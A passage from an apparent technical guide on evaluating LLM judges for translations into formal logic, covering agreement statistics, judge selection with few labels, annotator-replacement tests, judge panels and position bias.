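For sentence 3, judge X has two pairs right and one wrong, so its tau-b is 1/3. For sentence 5, judge Y has two pairs right but ranks one output above another where the annotators tied them, so its tau-b is 2/√(3 × 2), or 0.82. Over the five sentences, judge X averages 0.73 and judge Y averages 0.56.

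Tau-b gives no direct credit for recognizing a tie. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) gives an example with six translations, four of which people rate as equal. One metric finds all the ties but swaps the other two translations, while a second puts all six in strict order and so misses every tie. Their tau-b values are nearly equal, 0.78 and 0.77, but their pairwise accuracies are 93% and 60%. This matters for logic because annotators who rank by meaning will often tie several faithful formulas.

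Tau-b is also undefined when the judge or the annotators tie all the candidates, and researchers usually drop such items from the average. A judge can then raise its score by giving all the candidates equal marks on hard items. Deutsch and colleagues showed this with an automatic translation metric, whose average tau-b rose sharply when they rounded its scores into a few broad groups. Pairwise accuracy is always defined, so it is safer for sets of three.

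For top-1 accuracy, the judge's first choice is correct if the annotators also ranked it first, even in a tie. Judge X is correct for three of the five sentences and judge Y for all five. Judge Y's only ranking mistakes are about which of two wrong formulas is worse.

The formula for recovery is

recovery = (judge's average − random average) / (best possible average − random average).

If a faithful formula is worth 1 and any other formula 0, random choice averages 0.4 in this example and judge X averages 0.6. Judge X's recovery is therefore 0.2/0.6, or 33%, while judge Y's is 100%. The result depends on these values, and judge X's recovery rises to 57% if an understatement is worth half as much as a faithful formula.

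The last measure, Cohen's kappa, is for labels such as "accept" and "reject". It corrects the observed agreement, p_o, for the agreement expected by chance, p_e:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Suppose each judge accepts only the formulas it ranks first. Judge X then agrees with the annotators on 11 of the 15 formulas (73%). Judge X and the annotators each accept 6 formulas (40%), so chance agreement is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, and kappa is 0.44.

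| Measure | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | **60%** | 20% |
| Pairwise accuracy | **87%** | 73% |
| Average tau-b | **0.73** | 0.56 |
| Top-1 accuracy | 60% | **100%** |
| Recovery | 33% | **100%** |
| Kappa, accept or reject | 0.44 | **0.86** |

Five sentences are far too few to tell real judges apart, but more data would not remove this conflict, because the measures test different abilities. A system that sends one formula to a theorem prover should use judge Y. Judge X would be more useful for studying how serious different errors are.

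### When most candidates are correct

Raw agreement can be high even if a judge does nothing. Suppose that 90 of 100 formulas are faithful. One judge accepts everything, while another makes some mistakes but detects most of the errors:

| | Accepts everything | Checks each formula |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful formulas accepted | 90 of 90 | 80 of 90 |
| Unfaithful formulas rejected | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
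| Raw agreement | 90% | 88% |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.51 |

The first judge has a kappa of zero because its raw agreement and its expected chance agreement are both 90%. Anyone who selected by raw agreement would choose this judge, even though it cannot detect errors.

Real judges also score lower after correction for chance. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers that people had compared in pairs. The judge with the highest kappa, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an exact match of 0.849 but a kappa of only 0.511. Across all the judges, kappa was 0.34 to 0.41 lower than exact match. Chance probably explains less than half of Gemini's gap, since correcting 0.849 for chance would give about 0.70 if the two answers were equally common. Much of the rest probably comes from ties, because the researchers calculated exact match without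 the pairs that people had judged to be ties.

*Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* reports both percentage agreement and kappa for formal logic. Llama-3.3-70B agreed with the experts on 81.8% of 598 formulas (kappa 0.59), and GPT-5.4 agreed on 56.9% (kappa 0.24). The researchers excluded formulas that matched the reference exactly, because including them would have inflated agreement. They also deliberately included many formulas on which the judges disagreed, so these figures are probably lower than they would be on a random sample.

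Neither number shows which kind of mistake GPT-5.4 made. It was mostly too strict, and often rejected formulas that only renamed something, such as "patient_discharged" for "discharged". Anyone fixing the prompt needs to know separately how often the judge rejects faithful formulas and how often it accepts unfaithful ones.

Kappa changes with the share of faithful formulas, even if the judge's error rates stay the same. The checking judge in the table accepts 89% of faithful formulas and rejects 80% of unfaithful ones. Its kappa would be 0.69 if half of the formulas were faithful, 0.51 if 90% were, and 0.19 if 98% were. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR (2026)*, a benchmark of rule-breaking by coding agents, for example, Gemini 3 Flash had a kappa of 0.85 for one kind of violation but −0.01 and −0.02 for two rare kinds, despite high raw agreement on both. Kappas from calibration sets with different shares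 of faithful formulas are therefore not comparable.

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends averaging the judge's accuracy on the two classes instead. This gives the checking judge 84% and the judge that accepts everything 50%, whatever the mix of classes. In one of the paper's examples, about 8% of responses break a safety rule. Judge A catches 76% of the violations and clears 85% of the other responses, while judge B catches 57% and clears 92%. B scores higher on raw accuracy (90% to 85%) and on kappa calculated from the same counts (0.42 to 0.38), but A scores higher on balanced accuracy (81% to 75%). Balanced accuracy gives both classes equal weight, so it's the wrong measure if one kind of mistake is much more serious than the other.

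### Agreement across sentences and within them

A judge can agree well with people overall but be unable to rank the candidates for any one sentence. Suppose that people score three translations of an easy sentence 10, 9 and 8, and three translations of a hard one 3, 2 and 1. A judge scores the same translations 8, 9 and 10 for the easy sentence and 1, 2 and 3 for the hard one. It ranks both sets backwards, but the correlation over all six scores is 0.90 because it scores the easy sentence's translations much higher than the hard one's, as people do.

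Kappa can also be high for a judge that can't help choose between two candidates for the same sentence. If half the candidates are for easy sentences and half for hard ones, and 90% of the easy-sentence candidates are faithful but only 10% of the hard-sentence ones, a judge could accept every candidate for the easy sentences and reject every candidate for the hard ones. It would agree with the annotators 90% of the time and have a kappa of 0.8, even though it gave all the candidates for any one sentence the same verdict.

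*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025) compares 26 machine translation metrics, including an extreme case that uses only the source sentence and so gives every translation of that sentence the same score. Its average correlation with human scores within a sentence is therefore 0. Over all translations together, its correlation is 0.262, which ranks it 13th, ahead of BERTScore at 0.201.

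To separate the two abilities, write each score as the average for its sentence plus the candidate's deviation from that average. The deviations for a sentence add up to zero, so they have no covariance with the sentence averages. The covariance between the judge's scores and people's scores is therefore the covariance of the averages plus the covariance of the deviations. Dividing by the standard deviations of the two sets of scores gives

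r = √(s × t) × r_between + √((1 − s)(1 − t)) × r_within,

where *s* and *t* are the shares of the variance in the judge's scores and people's scores that come from differences between sentences. Only r_within, the correlation of the deviations, measures the ability to rank candidates for the same sentence.

Landesberg measured this on 5,000 chat prompts with four similar answers each, again comparing GPT-5's separate scores with the reference scores:

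| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlation over all answers | 0.47 |
| Correlation within prompts | 0.27 |
| Recovery | 21.0% |
| Top-1 accuracy | 31.6% |

Random choice would have a top-1 accuracy of 25%, so the judge added less than seven points. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. Putting these shares into the formula shows that ranking within prompts contributed only about 0.06 of the 0.47, so a judge that could not rank answers to the same prompt could still have reached 0.41. Some of the lost recovery came from ties, which a pairwise prompt can reduce.

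The most obvious difference between chat answers and logical translations is that a formula is usually either faithful or not. Landesberg also ran the test on 512 mathematics problems with 32 answers each, marked right or wrong, which is closer to logic. Only 30% of the variance in the reference labels was between problems, and the two correlations were closer together, at 0.38 overall and 0.30 within problems. But recovery was still only 30%. Other judges did better on chat, so low recovery is not inevitable. GPT-5.2 reached a within-prompt correlation of 0.70 and a recovery of 69.4% on a sample of 500 prompts.

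Easy candidates can inflate even within-prompt measures. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful answers to the main test, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery rose from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at separating the similar answers. A calibration set for logic would have the same problem if it included many absurd formulas that the generator would rarely write.

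Full rankings avoid the problem of sentence-level differences because every sentence uses the same set of ranks. The problem remains with scores and accept-or-reject verdicts, so researchers should calculate agreement for each sentence and then average the results.

### How much agreement is enough?

A judge's agreement with people means little unless we know how much people agree with one another. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior et al., 2025) measures 54 judges against the agreement among human annotators. It uses 1,994 answers to questions, many of which were about retrieved documents. Three annotators had scored each answer 0, 0.5 or 1, and the judges scored the answers by comparing each with a correct one.

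A judge first had to reach a correlation of 0.80 with the annotators' average score, and 36 did. The researchers then averaged each judge's kappa with the individual annotators and compared it with the average kappa between annotators, which was 0.801. A judge passed if its average kappa was no more than one standard deviation below the human average, and 27 of the 36 did. GPT-4o failed, with a correlation of 0.818 but a kappa of 0.728.

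Han and colleagues conclude that correlation is insufficient, because a judge can follow the same pattern as people but always be too harsh. For example, if a judge gives 7 out of 10 to Lean statements that people give 9, and 6 to those that people give 8, the correlation is perfect, but a threshold of 9 would reject them all. The argument is sound, but their data are weaker evidence for it, because raising the correlation threshold from 0.80 to 0.825 would have selected the same 27 judges without using kappa. The standard deviation also comes from only three pairs of annotators, so the pass mark is imprecise.

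Four of the 27 judges agreed with the annotators more than the annotators usually agreed with one another. The researchers leave open whether these judges are more reliable or miss subtleties on which people reasonably differ.

The answers in this test were ordinary text, and the judges had a correct answer to compare them with, so the closest task in logic is judging a formula against a reference formula rather than against the sentence alone. The human standard of 0.801 does not transfer either. The two annotators who ranked Lean formalizations agreed on about 70% of pairs, compared with 35% for random rankings, giving a kappa of roughly 0.54. Requiring 0.80 from a judge on that task would demand much more agreement than the annotators reached.

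A judge's agreement with annotators therefore has to be compared with human agreement on the same task. *LLMs instead of Human Judges* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) estimated a human upper limit for many of its 20 datasets by comparing individual annotators with the combined labels. On one dataset, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.72 and the human limit was 0.74, but on another they were 0.05 and 0.58.

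### Matching the measure to the use

Agreement on individual formulas matters less when the aim is to rank generators. In *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024), judges marked trivia answers from nine models. Some judges agreed with people on more than 90% of answers but gave a model a total score more than 10 points away from the human score. Mistral 7B, whose chance-corrected agreement was only 0.66, still ranked the nine models almost exactly as people did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.98. But those models ranged from small Llama 2 models to GPT-4 Turbo, so many of the differences in quality were probably large, and generators of similar quality are harder to rank.

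Collot and colleagues show why. Suppose that a judge accepts a share *a* of faithful formulas and a share *f* of unfaithful ones. If a generator's true share of faithful formulas is *x*, the judge will accept

ax + f(1 − x) = f + (a − f)x.

The measured gap between two generators is therefore the true gap multiplied by a − f, a quantity called Youden's J. For the checking judge, J is 0.89 − 0.20 = 0.69. On the corrected FOLIO entries, Gemma 4 31B led GPT-4o-mini by 12.7 points, and this judge would measure a lead of about 9. The order stays the same if the judge's error rates are the same for both generators, but it can reverse if the judge is stricter with one of them.

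When a judge is used as a filter, what matters most is the share of accepted formulas that are faithful, which depends on the share of all formulas that are faithful. If 90% of all formulas are faithful, 98% of those the checking judge accepts are faithful, but if only half are, the figure drops to 82%. Decisions to accept or reject need separate agreement figures for each verdict. Zhang and colleagues' pair of judges agreed with people on 54 of 59 Lean outputs, but people confirmed 44 of 46 acceptances and only 10 of 13 rejections.

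| Use | Main measures | Also check | Misleading alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking one formula | Top-1 accuracy and recovery | Ties for first place, and sets with no faithful formula | Correlation over all sentences |
| Ranking generators | Agreement with people's order of the generators, and Youden's J | Error rates for each generator separately | Agreement on individual formulas |
| Filtering data | Share of accepted formulas that are faithful | Share of faithful formulas kept, especially for hard sentences | Raw agreement |
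| Accepting or rejecting | Error rates for faithful and unfaithful formulas | Balanced accuracy, and kappa compared with human agreement | Raw agreement |

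## Choosing among judge models with few labels

The judge model with the highest score on a small calibration set may have come first by luck, and even if it is the best candidate, it may not be good enough to stand in for a human annotator. These two possibilities need different tests, because the best of five poor judges is still poor, and two judges can both be good enough even if nobody can tell which is better.

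### Is the lead larger than chance?

A judge's score depends partly on which sentences happened to be in the calibration set. Paired resampling estimates how much the gap between two judges would vary with other sentences of the same kind. For a set of 87 sentences, it works like this:

1. Draw 87 sentences at random from the set, returning each one before the next draw, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
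2. Score every judge on that same draw.
3. Record the gap between the judges.
4. Repeat a few thousand times.

The middle 95% of the recorded gaps is an approximate 95% confidence interval. If it includes zero, the labels are not enough to tell which judge is better. Each draw should take a sentence together with all its candidates, because their ranks depend on one another. If several sentences come from the same story, as in FOLIO, each draw should take a whole story.

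Both judges need the same draw because their scores alone do not determine how reliable the gap is. Suppose that judge P puts the best candidate first for 80 of 100 sentences and judge Q for 72. The sentences that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the gap. If only P is right on *b* sentences and only Q on *c*, the standard error of the gap is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n,

where *n* is the number of sentences. The same scores of 80 and 72 can then mean quite different things:

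| Only P right | Only Q right | Gap | Standard error | Gap ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 8 points | 3.4 points | 2.4 |
| 24 | 16 | 8 points | 6.3 points | 1.3 |

P's lead is probably real in the first case but could easily be luck in the second. Published comparisons of judges should therefore include the verdicts for each sentence as well as the totals.

The formula also gives a rough idea of how large a gap between judges a small set can detect. If exactly one of the two judges is right on 20% of sentences, the observed gap has to be nearly 10 points to reach two standard errors with 87 sentences. For an observed gap of 5 points to reach two standard errors, the set needs more than 300 sentences. Even with that many, a true gap of 5 points will reach two standard errors only about half the time.

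The published scores of o3-mini, GPT-4o and Gemini are totals, so nobody can resample the 87 records from them, but they do set an upper limit on the sampling error. The following calculation is not from the paper and assumes pooled errors and no ties. Squaring a judge's RMSE gives its mean squared error, *m*. The error on a single record lies between 0 and 8/3, so its variance is at most m(8/3 − m). The variance reaches that limit only if the judge ranks every record either perfectly or in exact reverse.

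| Judge | Mean squared error | Largest possible standard error |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.13 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.79 | 0.13 |

o3-mini leads GPT-4o by 0.33. If the two judges' errors are independent, the standard error of that gap is at most 0.17, so the lead is at least two standard errors. The true figure is probably smaller, because few rankings are likely to be exact reversals and because judges tend to find the same records hard. The lead is therefore probably real.

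The order of the other two, GPT-4o and Gemini, is undecided. The gap between them is equivalent to about five swaps of neighbouring candidates over all 87 records. Even if they had ranked every other record identically, equally good judges would produce a five-to-none split by chance about one time in 16.

### When the winner changes

Zhang and colleagues, who compared judges on Lean statements from miniF2F and ProofNet, published separate results for each dataset and annotator. The table gives the share of pairs that each judge ordered in the same way as the annotator when it answered nine narrow questions:

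| Dataset and annotator | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F, first annotator | **72.7%** | 69.3% | 69.3% |
| miniF2F, second annotator | **64.0%** | 58.7% | 60.0% |
| ProofNet, first annotator | 69.3% | 69.3% | **75.3%** |
| ProofNet, second annotator | 69.3% | **72.0%** | 70.7% |

Each of the three judges agrees best with an annotator in at least one comparison. A team with only ProofNet labels would choose GPT-5.4 if the labels came from the first annotator and GPT-4.1 if they came from the second. The best judge can also depend on the measure. On miniF2F with the first annotator, GPT-4.1-mini leads on pairwise agreement but ties with GPT-4.1 on exact match, at 40%.

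Most of these leads are small. Each percentage comes from 150 pairs, so GPT-4.1's win in the last row amounts to two pairs. Even if the pairs were independent, the standard error of each percentage would be nearly 4 points, and pairs from the same statement are not independent. The simplest explanation is that the three judges are about equally good and chance decides the winner. Real differences between the datasets may also exist, but 50 statements from each are too few to establish them.

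The same data easily rule out DeepSeek-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which scored about 15 points lower on average than the other judges. A small calibration set therefore helps remove weak judges, but it often can't rank the good ones. When several good judges are effectively tied, choosing by cost is sensible.

Resampling accounts for chance in which sentences were drawn from one source, but it does not show how a judge will do on another kind of text. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini judge whether formalizations covered every claim in their sources, then compared its verdicts with human labels on four datasets. It wrongly rejected 0.3% of complete formalizations on ProofNet and 47.5% on e-SNLI, a set of everyday inferences with explanations. A calibration set drawn only from ProofNet would not have revealed the high error rate on e-SNLI, however many labels it had.

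### Why the winner's score is too high

The highest score also usually overestimates how well the chosen judge will do later, because scores depend partly on luck and the top scorer was usually luckier than average.

Suppose that every judge in a comparison would put the best candidate first 70% of the time in the long run. On 87 sentences, the standard error is about 5 points, so some judges will score above 70% and others below it. The expected score of the winner depends on how many configurations compete, where a configuration is one model with one prompt:

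| Configurations compared | Expected score of the winner | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 74% | 70% |
| 10 | 78% | 70% |
| 30 | 80% | 70% |

These figures assume that the configurations make independent mistakes. In practice they share many, which reduces the excess but doesn't remove it.

The selected configuration may also be worse than one that scored lower by chance. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, use a standard bound on this loss, proportional to √(log C / n) for *C* configurations and *n* labels. Doubling the configurations from 21 to 42 raises the bound by only 11%, while cutting the labels from 300 to 100 raises it by 73%. Trying a few more prompts therefore raises the bound fairly little, but only if there are enough labels to compare them.

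Tuning a judge's prompt is also a form of selection, even when nobody counts the attempts. Suppose a judge gets both "unless" sentences in the calibration set wrong, and a developer adds a rule to the prompt that fixes them. The score rises by two sentences, but the rule may not work for other uses of "unless". The problem is more obvious if sentences used as worked examples in the prompt also count toward the score.

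To estimate the chosen judge's accuracy without selection bias, a team can test it on a held-out set that played no part in choosing the model, the prompt or the scale. With 100 labelled sentences, the team might use 60 to choose the judge and 40 to measure it. If the true accuracy is 70%, the standard error on 40 sentences is about 7 points, so the estimate is imprecise, but the selection process doesn't inflate it. The team can use the held-out set only once, because if it revises the prompt after a disappointing result, those 40 sentences become part of the calibration set.

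When labels are too scarce to reserve 40, resampling can help. Each random draw leaves out about 37% of the sentences. A program can choose the best configuration on the drawn sentences, score it on the ones left out, and average the scores over many draws. This uses every label and measures how well the selection method works. It can't correct for a prompt that someone wrote to suit the sentences after reading all of them.

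### Is the best judge good enough?

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that compares the judge with each human annotator in turn:

1. Leave out one annotator.
2. For each item, measure how closely the judge agrees with the remaining annotators, and how closely the omitted annotator agrees with them.
3. Calculate the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the omitted annotator, and the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the judge. A tie counts toward both.
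4. Subtract a margin from the annotator's share, because human labels cost more.
5. Test whether the judge's share is significantly larger than the reduced share.
6. Repeat this for every annotator, and correct for having run several tests.
7. Pass the judge if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

The measure of agreement in step 2 depends on the type of label. Calderon and colleagues use the share of matching answers for categories and negative RMSE for numbers. For a ranking of three candidates, each sentence could be one item, with pairwise accuracy as the measure.

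For the test in step 5, each item gets a value of 1 if the omitted annotator is closer to the others, −1 if the judge is closer, and 0 for a tie. If *d* is the average of these values, *s* their standard deviation, *n* the number of items and ε the margin, then

t = (d − ε) / (s/√n).

A large negative value favours the judge. Suppose that over 87 items the judge does at least as well on 70 and the annotator does at least as well on 66. The judge is then closer on 21 items, the annotator on 17, and they tie on the other 49. This makes d = −4/87, or −0.046, and s about 0.66. With a margin of 0.1, t is about −2.05, which gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.02. This is below the usual limit of 0.05, so the comparison on its own would be a win for the judge.

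The correction for several tests is stricter. Calderon and colleagues recommend the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which limits the expected share of false wins among all wins. For three annotators, it sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them with 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027 in turn. The judge wins every comparison up to the last one that meets its limit. A p-value of 0.02 therefore counts as a win only if the p-values for the other two annotators are also at most 0.027.

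The result also depends heavily on the margin:

| Annotators | Recommended margin | t in the example |
|---|---|---|
| No allowance for cost | 0 | −0.65 |
| Crowd workers | 0.1 | −2.05 |
| Skilled annotators, such as trained students | 0.15 | −2.76 |
| Trusted experts | 0.2 | −3.46 |

Experts get the largest margin because their labels cost the most, so the judge has the most leeway against the most reliable annotators. If the counts were reversed, with the annotator closer on 21 items and the judge on 17, a margin of 0.2 would still give t = −2.17. With three such results, the judge would pass even though every annotator did slightly better. This may be reasonable when the aim is to save money, but a smaller margin is safer for premises that go straight to a theorem prover. Calderon and colleagues found that nearly every judge failed with margins below 0.05 and nearly every judge passed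 with margins above 0.3, so researchers should fix the margin before they see the results.

The test needs at least 30 items. Calderon and colleagues found that 50 to 100 are usually enough, though a margin of 0.1 often requires 100 to 150. A judge may fail on 50 items only because that is too few to show it is good enough. Weak annotators bias the result in the judge's favour, because the judge then has to match the group only as well as a careless person does, so Calderon and colleagues want every report to include how well the annotators agree with one another.

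They also average the judge's share from step 3 over all annotators and recommend comparing judges by this average. In the example, the share for one annotator is 70/87, or 0.80. The average can mislead when one label dominates. On SummEval, a set of human ratings of summaries, Mistral 7B had the highest average of six judges, although its correlation with people was only 0.12. Its average was high mostly because of the ratings for factual consistency, where people gave the top score 89% of the time and Mistral also gave very high scores. A judge that accepts nearly every formula would benefit in the same way if most formulas were faithful.

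### A test without shared annotators

The alternative annotator test needs enough labels from each person to compare that person with the judge. These are hard to get when many people each label only a few sentences. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, propose a version that needs at least three labels per item but not the annotators' identities.

A program draws items at random, as in paired resampling, along with three human labels for each item. It then copies this set, replacing one of the three labels for each item with the judge's. For both sets it calculates Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, as kappa does, but works with any number of annotators. It repeats this many times. The judge passes if alpha for the mixed set, plus a small margin, exceeds alpha for the human set in at least 95% of the draws.

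The default margin is 10% of human disagreement. If human agreement is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40 and the margin is 0.04, so the mixed set needs an agreement above 0.56. If human agreement is 0.90, the margin shrinks to 0.01. The margin is therefore small on tasks that people find clear. For logic, this rule seems more sensible than a margin that grows with the cost of the annotators.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 judges on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Eleven of the datasets did not meet the older test's requirements. The judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, and in 95 when each judge used its best prompting method. Some of that rise may be a selection effect, unless Omar and colleagues used separate items to choose the best method. About 100 items were often enough for the test. They advise against using it when human agreement is below 0.2.

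Both tests measure whether a judge's verdicts resemble those of a group of annotators, including any mistakes the annotators share. Passing either test therefore supports using the judge in place of another annotator of the same quality, but does not show that its verdicts are correct.

### Labelling where judges disagree

If two judges give the same verdict on a formula, a human label for it doesn't help determine which judge is better. Good judges agree on most formulas, so most labels in a random sample are wasted. It is more efficient to run both judges on many unlabelled formulas first, then have people label mainly the ones on which the judges differ.

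In *Damage Predicts Recovery*, Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026) used this method to choose a judge for answers to financial questions. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 judged the same 3,000 responses and disagreed on 252. One of the researchers labelled those 252, plus another 252 on which the judges agreed, without seeing either judge's verdicts.

These 504 labels are not a fair sample, because disagreements make up half of them but only 8.4% of all the responses. Each group therefore needs to count in proportion to its true size:

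accuracy = 0.084 × accuracy on disagreements + 0.916 × accuracy on agreements.

After this weighting, DeepSeek matched the human labels on 91.4% of responses and Claude on 90.0%. The other rows in this table are not from the paper. They follow from those two figures, because exactly one judge can be right when two give opposite verdicts:

| | DeepSeek | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on disagreements | 58% | 42% |
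| Accuracy on agreements | 94% | 94% |
| Average of all 504 labels, unweighted | 76% | 68% |
| Weighted accuracy | 91.4% | 90.0% |

Without the weights, both judges would look much worse than they are, and the gap between them would be 8 points instead of 1.4.

The method made this small gap detectable. The human labels matched DeepSeek on about 147 of the disagreements and Claude on about 105. Two equally good judges would produce a split this uneven less than 1% of the time. A random sample of 504 responses would have contained only about 42 disagreements. The expected split would then have been roughly 25 to 17, which could easily occur by chance.

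Some agreements still need to be labelled. Both judges were wrong on about 6% of the responses on which they agreed, or more than 150 of the 3,000. Labelling only the disagreements would have missed all of these mistakes and left it unclear whether the better judge was good enough.

Besides accuracy, Ye and colleagues considered how strict each judge was. DeepSeek tended to reject answers that the researcher accepted, while Claude tended to accept answers that the researcher rejected. They preferred DeepSeek because it was less likely to give credit for doubtful answers. When they repeated the scoring with Claude, scores rose by 4 to 15 points, but every significant difference they had found kept its direction. When the choice between two judges is close, repeating the scoring with the other judge can matter more than which one is chosen.

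For rankings, people could label the sentences for which two judges put different candidates first. With more than two judges, they could split the sentences into a group on which all the judges agree and a group on which they don't.

Weights can also make a result fragile. Xu and colleagues labelled 25 drafts from ProofNet as faithful or unfaithful to their sources and compared these labels with a judge's verdicts. In the raw sample, the judge wrongly rejected 17% of the faithful drafts and missed 46% of the unfaithful ones. The weighted rates they published for the dataset are 0.6% and 73.3%. Only 13 of the drafts were unfaithful, so a single heavily weighted label could change the second rate a lot. A report should include the number of labels in each group along with the weighted result.

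### One judge or a panel

A team can also combine the verdicts of several judges instead of choosing one. In theory, adding a judge never hurts if the reliability of every judge is known. The best combination is a weighted vote in which a judge that is right with probability *p* has a weight of log(p/(1 − p)). A judge that is right 70% of the time has a weight of 0.85. One that is right 30% of the time has a weight of −0.85, which makes it equally useful because its vote is reversed. Only a judge that is right half the time has a weight of zero.

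This doesn't mean that a panel will choose better formulas. Suppose that one judge is right 90% of the time and two others 70% of the time, and that they make independent mistakes. The two weaker judges have a combined weight of 1.7, less than the best judge's 2.2, so they can never overrule it. The panel always makes the same choice as the best judge, but the weaker votes change how likely that choice is to be right:

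| The two weaker judges | Chance that the best judge is right |
|---|---|
| Both agree with it | 98% |
| One agrees with it | 90% |
| Neither agrees with it | 62% |

*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) tested panels of 38 to 174 judges on four sets of paired answers for which the better answer was known. It compared each full panel with its three, five or ten most accurate judges. Before the panel's probabilities were adjusted, the smaller groups did better. On JudgeBench, the best three judges chose the better answer 80.3% of the time, compared with 73.9% for all 38 together.

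The result reversed after Li used labelled examples to adjust the probabilities. Li measured the negative log-likelihood, which is the average of −log of the probability that the panel gave to the right answer, so lower is better. On JudgeBench, the full panel scored 0.016 and the best five judges scored 0.019. On RewardBench 2, the scores were 0.006 and 0.013. The full panel scored better in every comparison except the one against the best ten judges on the LLMBar benchmark.

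However, the adjusted scores are surprisingly low. Whenever a panel favours the wrong answer, it gives the right one a probability of at most one half, which adds at least 0.69 to the total. An average of 0.016 therefore allows mistakes on at most 2.3% of pairs, yet the same panel was wrong on 26% before the adjustment. Rescaling a single probability would not normally produce such an improvement. The right answer may have been in the same position for nearly every pair in the data, so that the adjustment could learn the position. Until someone explains these scores, they are weak evidence for keeping every judge. The theoretical argument still holds, but it assumes that the judges' reliability is known, and a small calibration set gives only a rough estimate.

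Zhu and colleagues studied how many labels a panel of judges needs, using seven judges, mostly small models, on four benchmarks. They compared simple combinations, such as an average or a weighted vote, with a table that holds a separate estimated probability for every pattern of verdicts. If each of seven judges can answer "A", "B" or "tie", there are 3⁷, or 2,187, possible patterns. With 87 labelled examples, nearly all of these patterns would have no examples.

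The simple combinations had a lower average error in 16 of 20 comparisons, and the difference was statistically clear in 11. When Zhu and colleagues used the labels to choose how many of the seven judges to include in the table, the average choice was between about 1.5 and 4. At the largest label budgets, these smaller panels also had lower errors than the seven-judge table, for example 0.045 against 0.059 on SummEval. This does not directly contradict Li, because Li used a weighted vote, which needs far fewer labels per judge than a table does.

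A table can be worth the labels needed to fit it when the judges' verdicts are informative only in combination. Zhu and colleagues constructed a case in which the right answer depended on six verdicts together. The table's error fell from 0.224 to 0.061 as the number of labels increased from 16 to 512. They found little sign of such patterns in the real benchmarks.

In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead used features of each text to predict which of ten judges would be most reliable for it. On summaries and on answers that used retrieved documents, performance peaked with about five to eight judges and fell slightly as more were added. But the method has to learn a separate prediction for every judge, so it is poorly suited to a calibration set of about a hundred sentences.

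None of these experiments used translations into logic, and most had several hundred labels. For a panel, Zhu and colleagues suggest dividing the labels 1:2:1 between ordering the judges, fitting the combination and selecting the final version. With 87 sentences, that leaves about 22 for selection, far too few to separate similar options. They advise starting with a strong single judge and a few simple combinations, and adding complexity only when it produces a clear gain on separate labels. For a small logic set, a vote among two or three good judges could be one more configuration in the comparison. It should be chosen only if it beats the best single judge by more than the sampling error, since it needs two or three times as many calls.

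## Testing the judge for inconsistency and bias

The judge that agrees best with people can still change its verdict when nothing relevant has changed, or make mistakes that favour one generator. An agreement score does not separate these faults from other errors, so each fault needs its own test. Testing is easier with formulas than with most text, because a solver can prove that two differently written formulas mean the same thing, or that a small edit has changed the meaning.

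### Repeated runs and swapped candidates

A language model's output is partly random, so the same prompt can produce different verdicts. To measure this, a researcher can run each prompt several times and count how often two runs disagree. If the judge accepts a formula with probability *p* on each run, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). A judge that accepts a formula nine times out of ten therefore gives different verdicts in 18% of pairs of runs.

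In *Beyond Gold Standards*, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini score 50 statements written for Isabelle, another proof assistant. The model scored each statement three times at each of five temperatures, the setting that controls how random the output is. The overall average stayed stable, but the scores for logic, mathematics and quality varied somewhat between runs.

The average can stay the same even when individual verdicts change, for example if five of the 50 switch from "yes" to "no" and five others switch from "no" to "yes". A quarter of the overall score also came from the proof checker, which always gives the same answer for the same input. Anyone who uses a judge to choose between formulas should count the changes for each formula. GPT-5.2 once graded two identical copies of a Lean statement 10 and 2, a difference that would barely change an average over many statements.

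Taking the majority of three runs makes the verdicts more consistent. The judge in the example above would then accept the formula 97% of the time, and two such majority votes would disagree only about 5% of the time. But this takes three times as many judge calls, and it makes mistakes the judge already makes on most runs even more frequent. If the judge accepts a faithful formula on only 10% of runs, the majority will accept it about 3% of the time.

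A judge has position bias if it favours a formula because of its place in the prompt. Showing the judge each pair in both orders tests for this, but random variation also produces conflicting verdicts, so the direction of the conflicts matters. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs in both orders and picks the same formula both times in 70 of them. If it picks whichever formula came first in 24 of the other pairs and whichever came second in 6, it favours the first position. A split of 15 and 15 would look more like random variation.

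*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports severe position bias in GPT-3.5-Turbo. When the model compared answers to general instructions, the order of the answers affected its verdicts on more than 96% of the instructions. GPT-3.5-Turbo is now very old, so this figure is not an estimate for current models. The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and count conflicting verdicts as a tie, but this doubles the number of calls and can hide a real difference in quality.

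### Cycles

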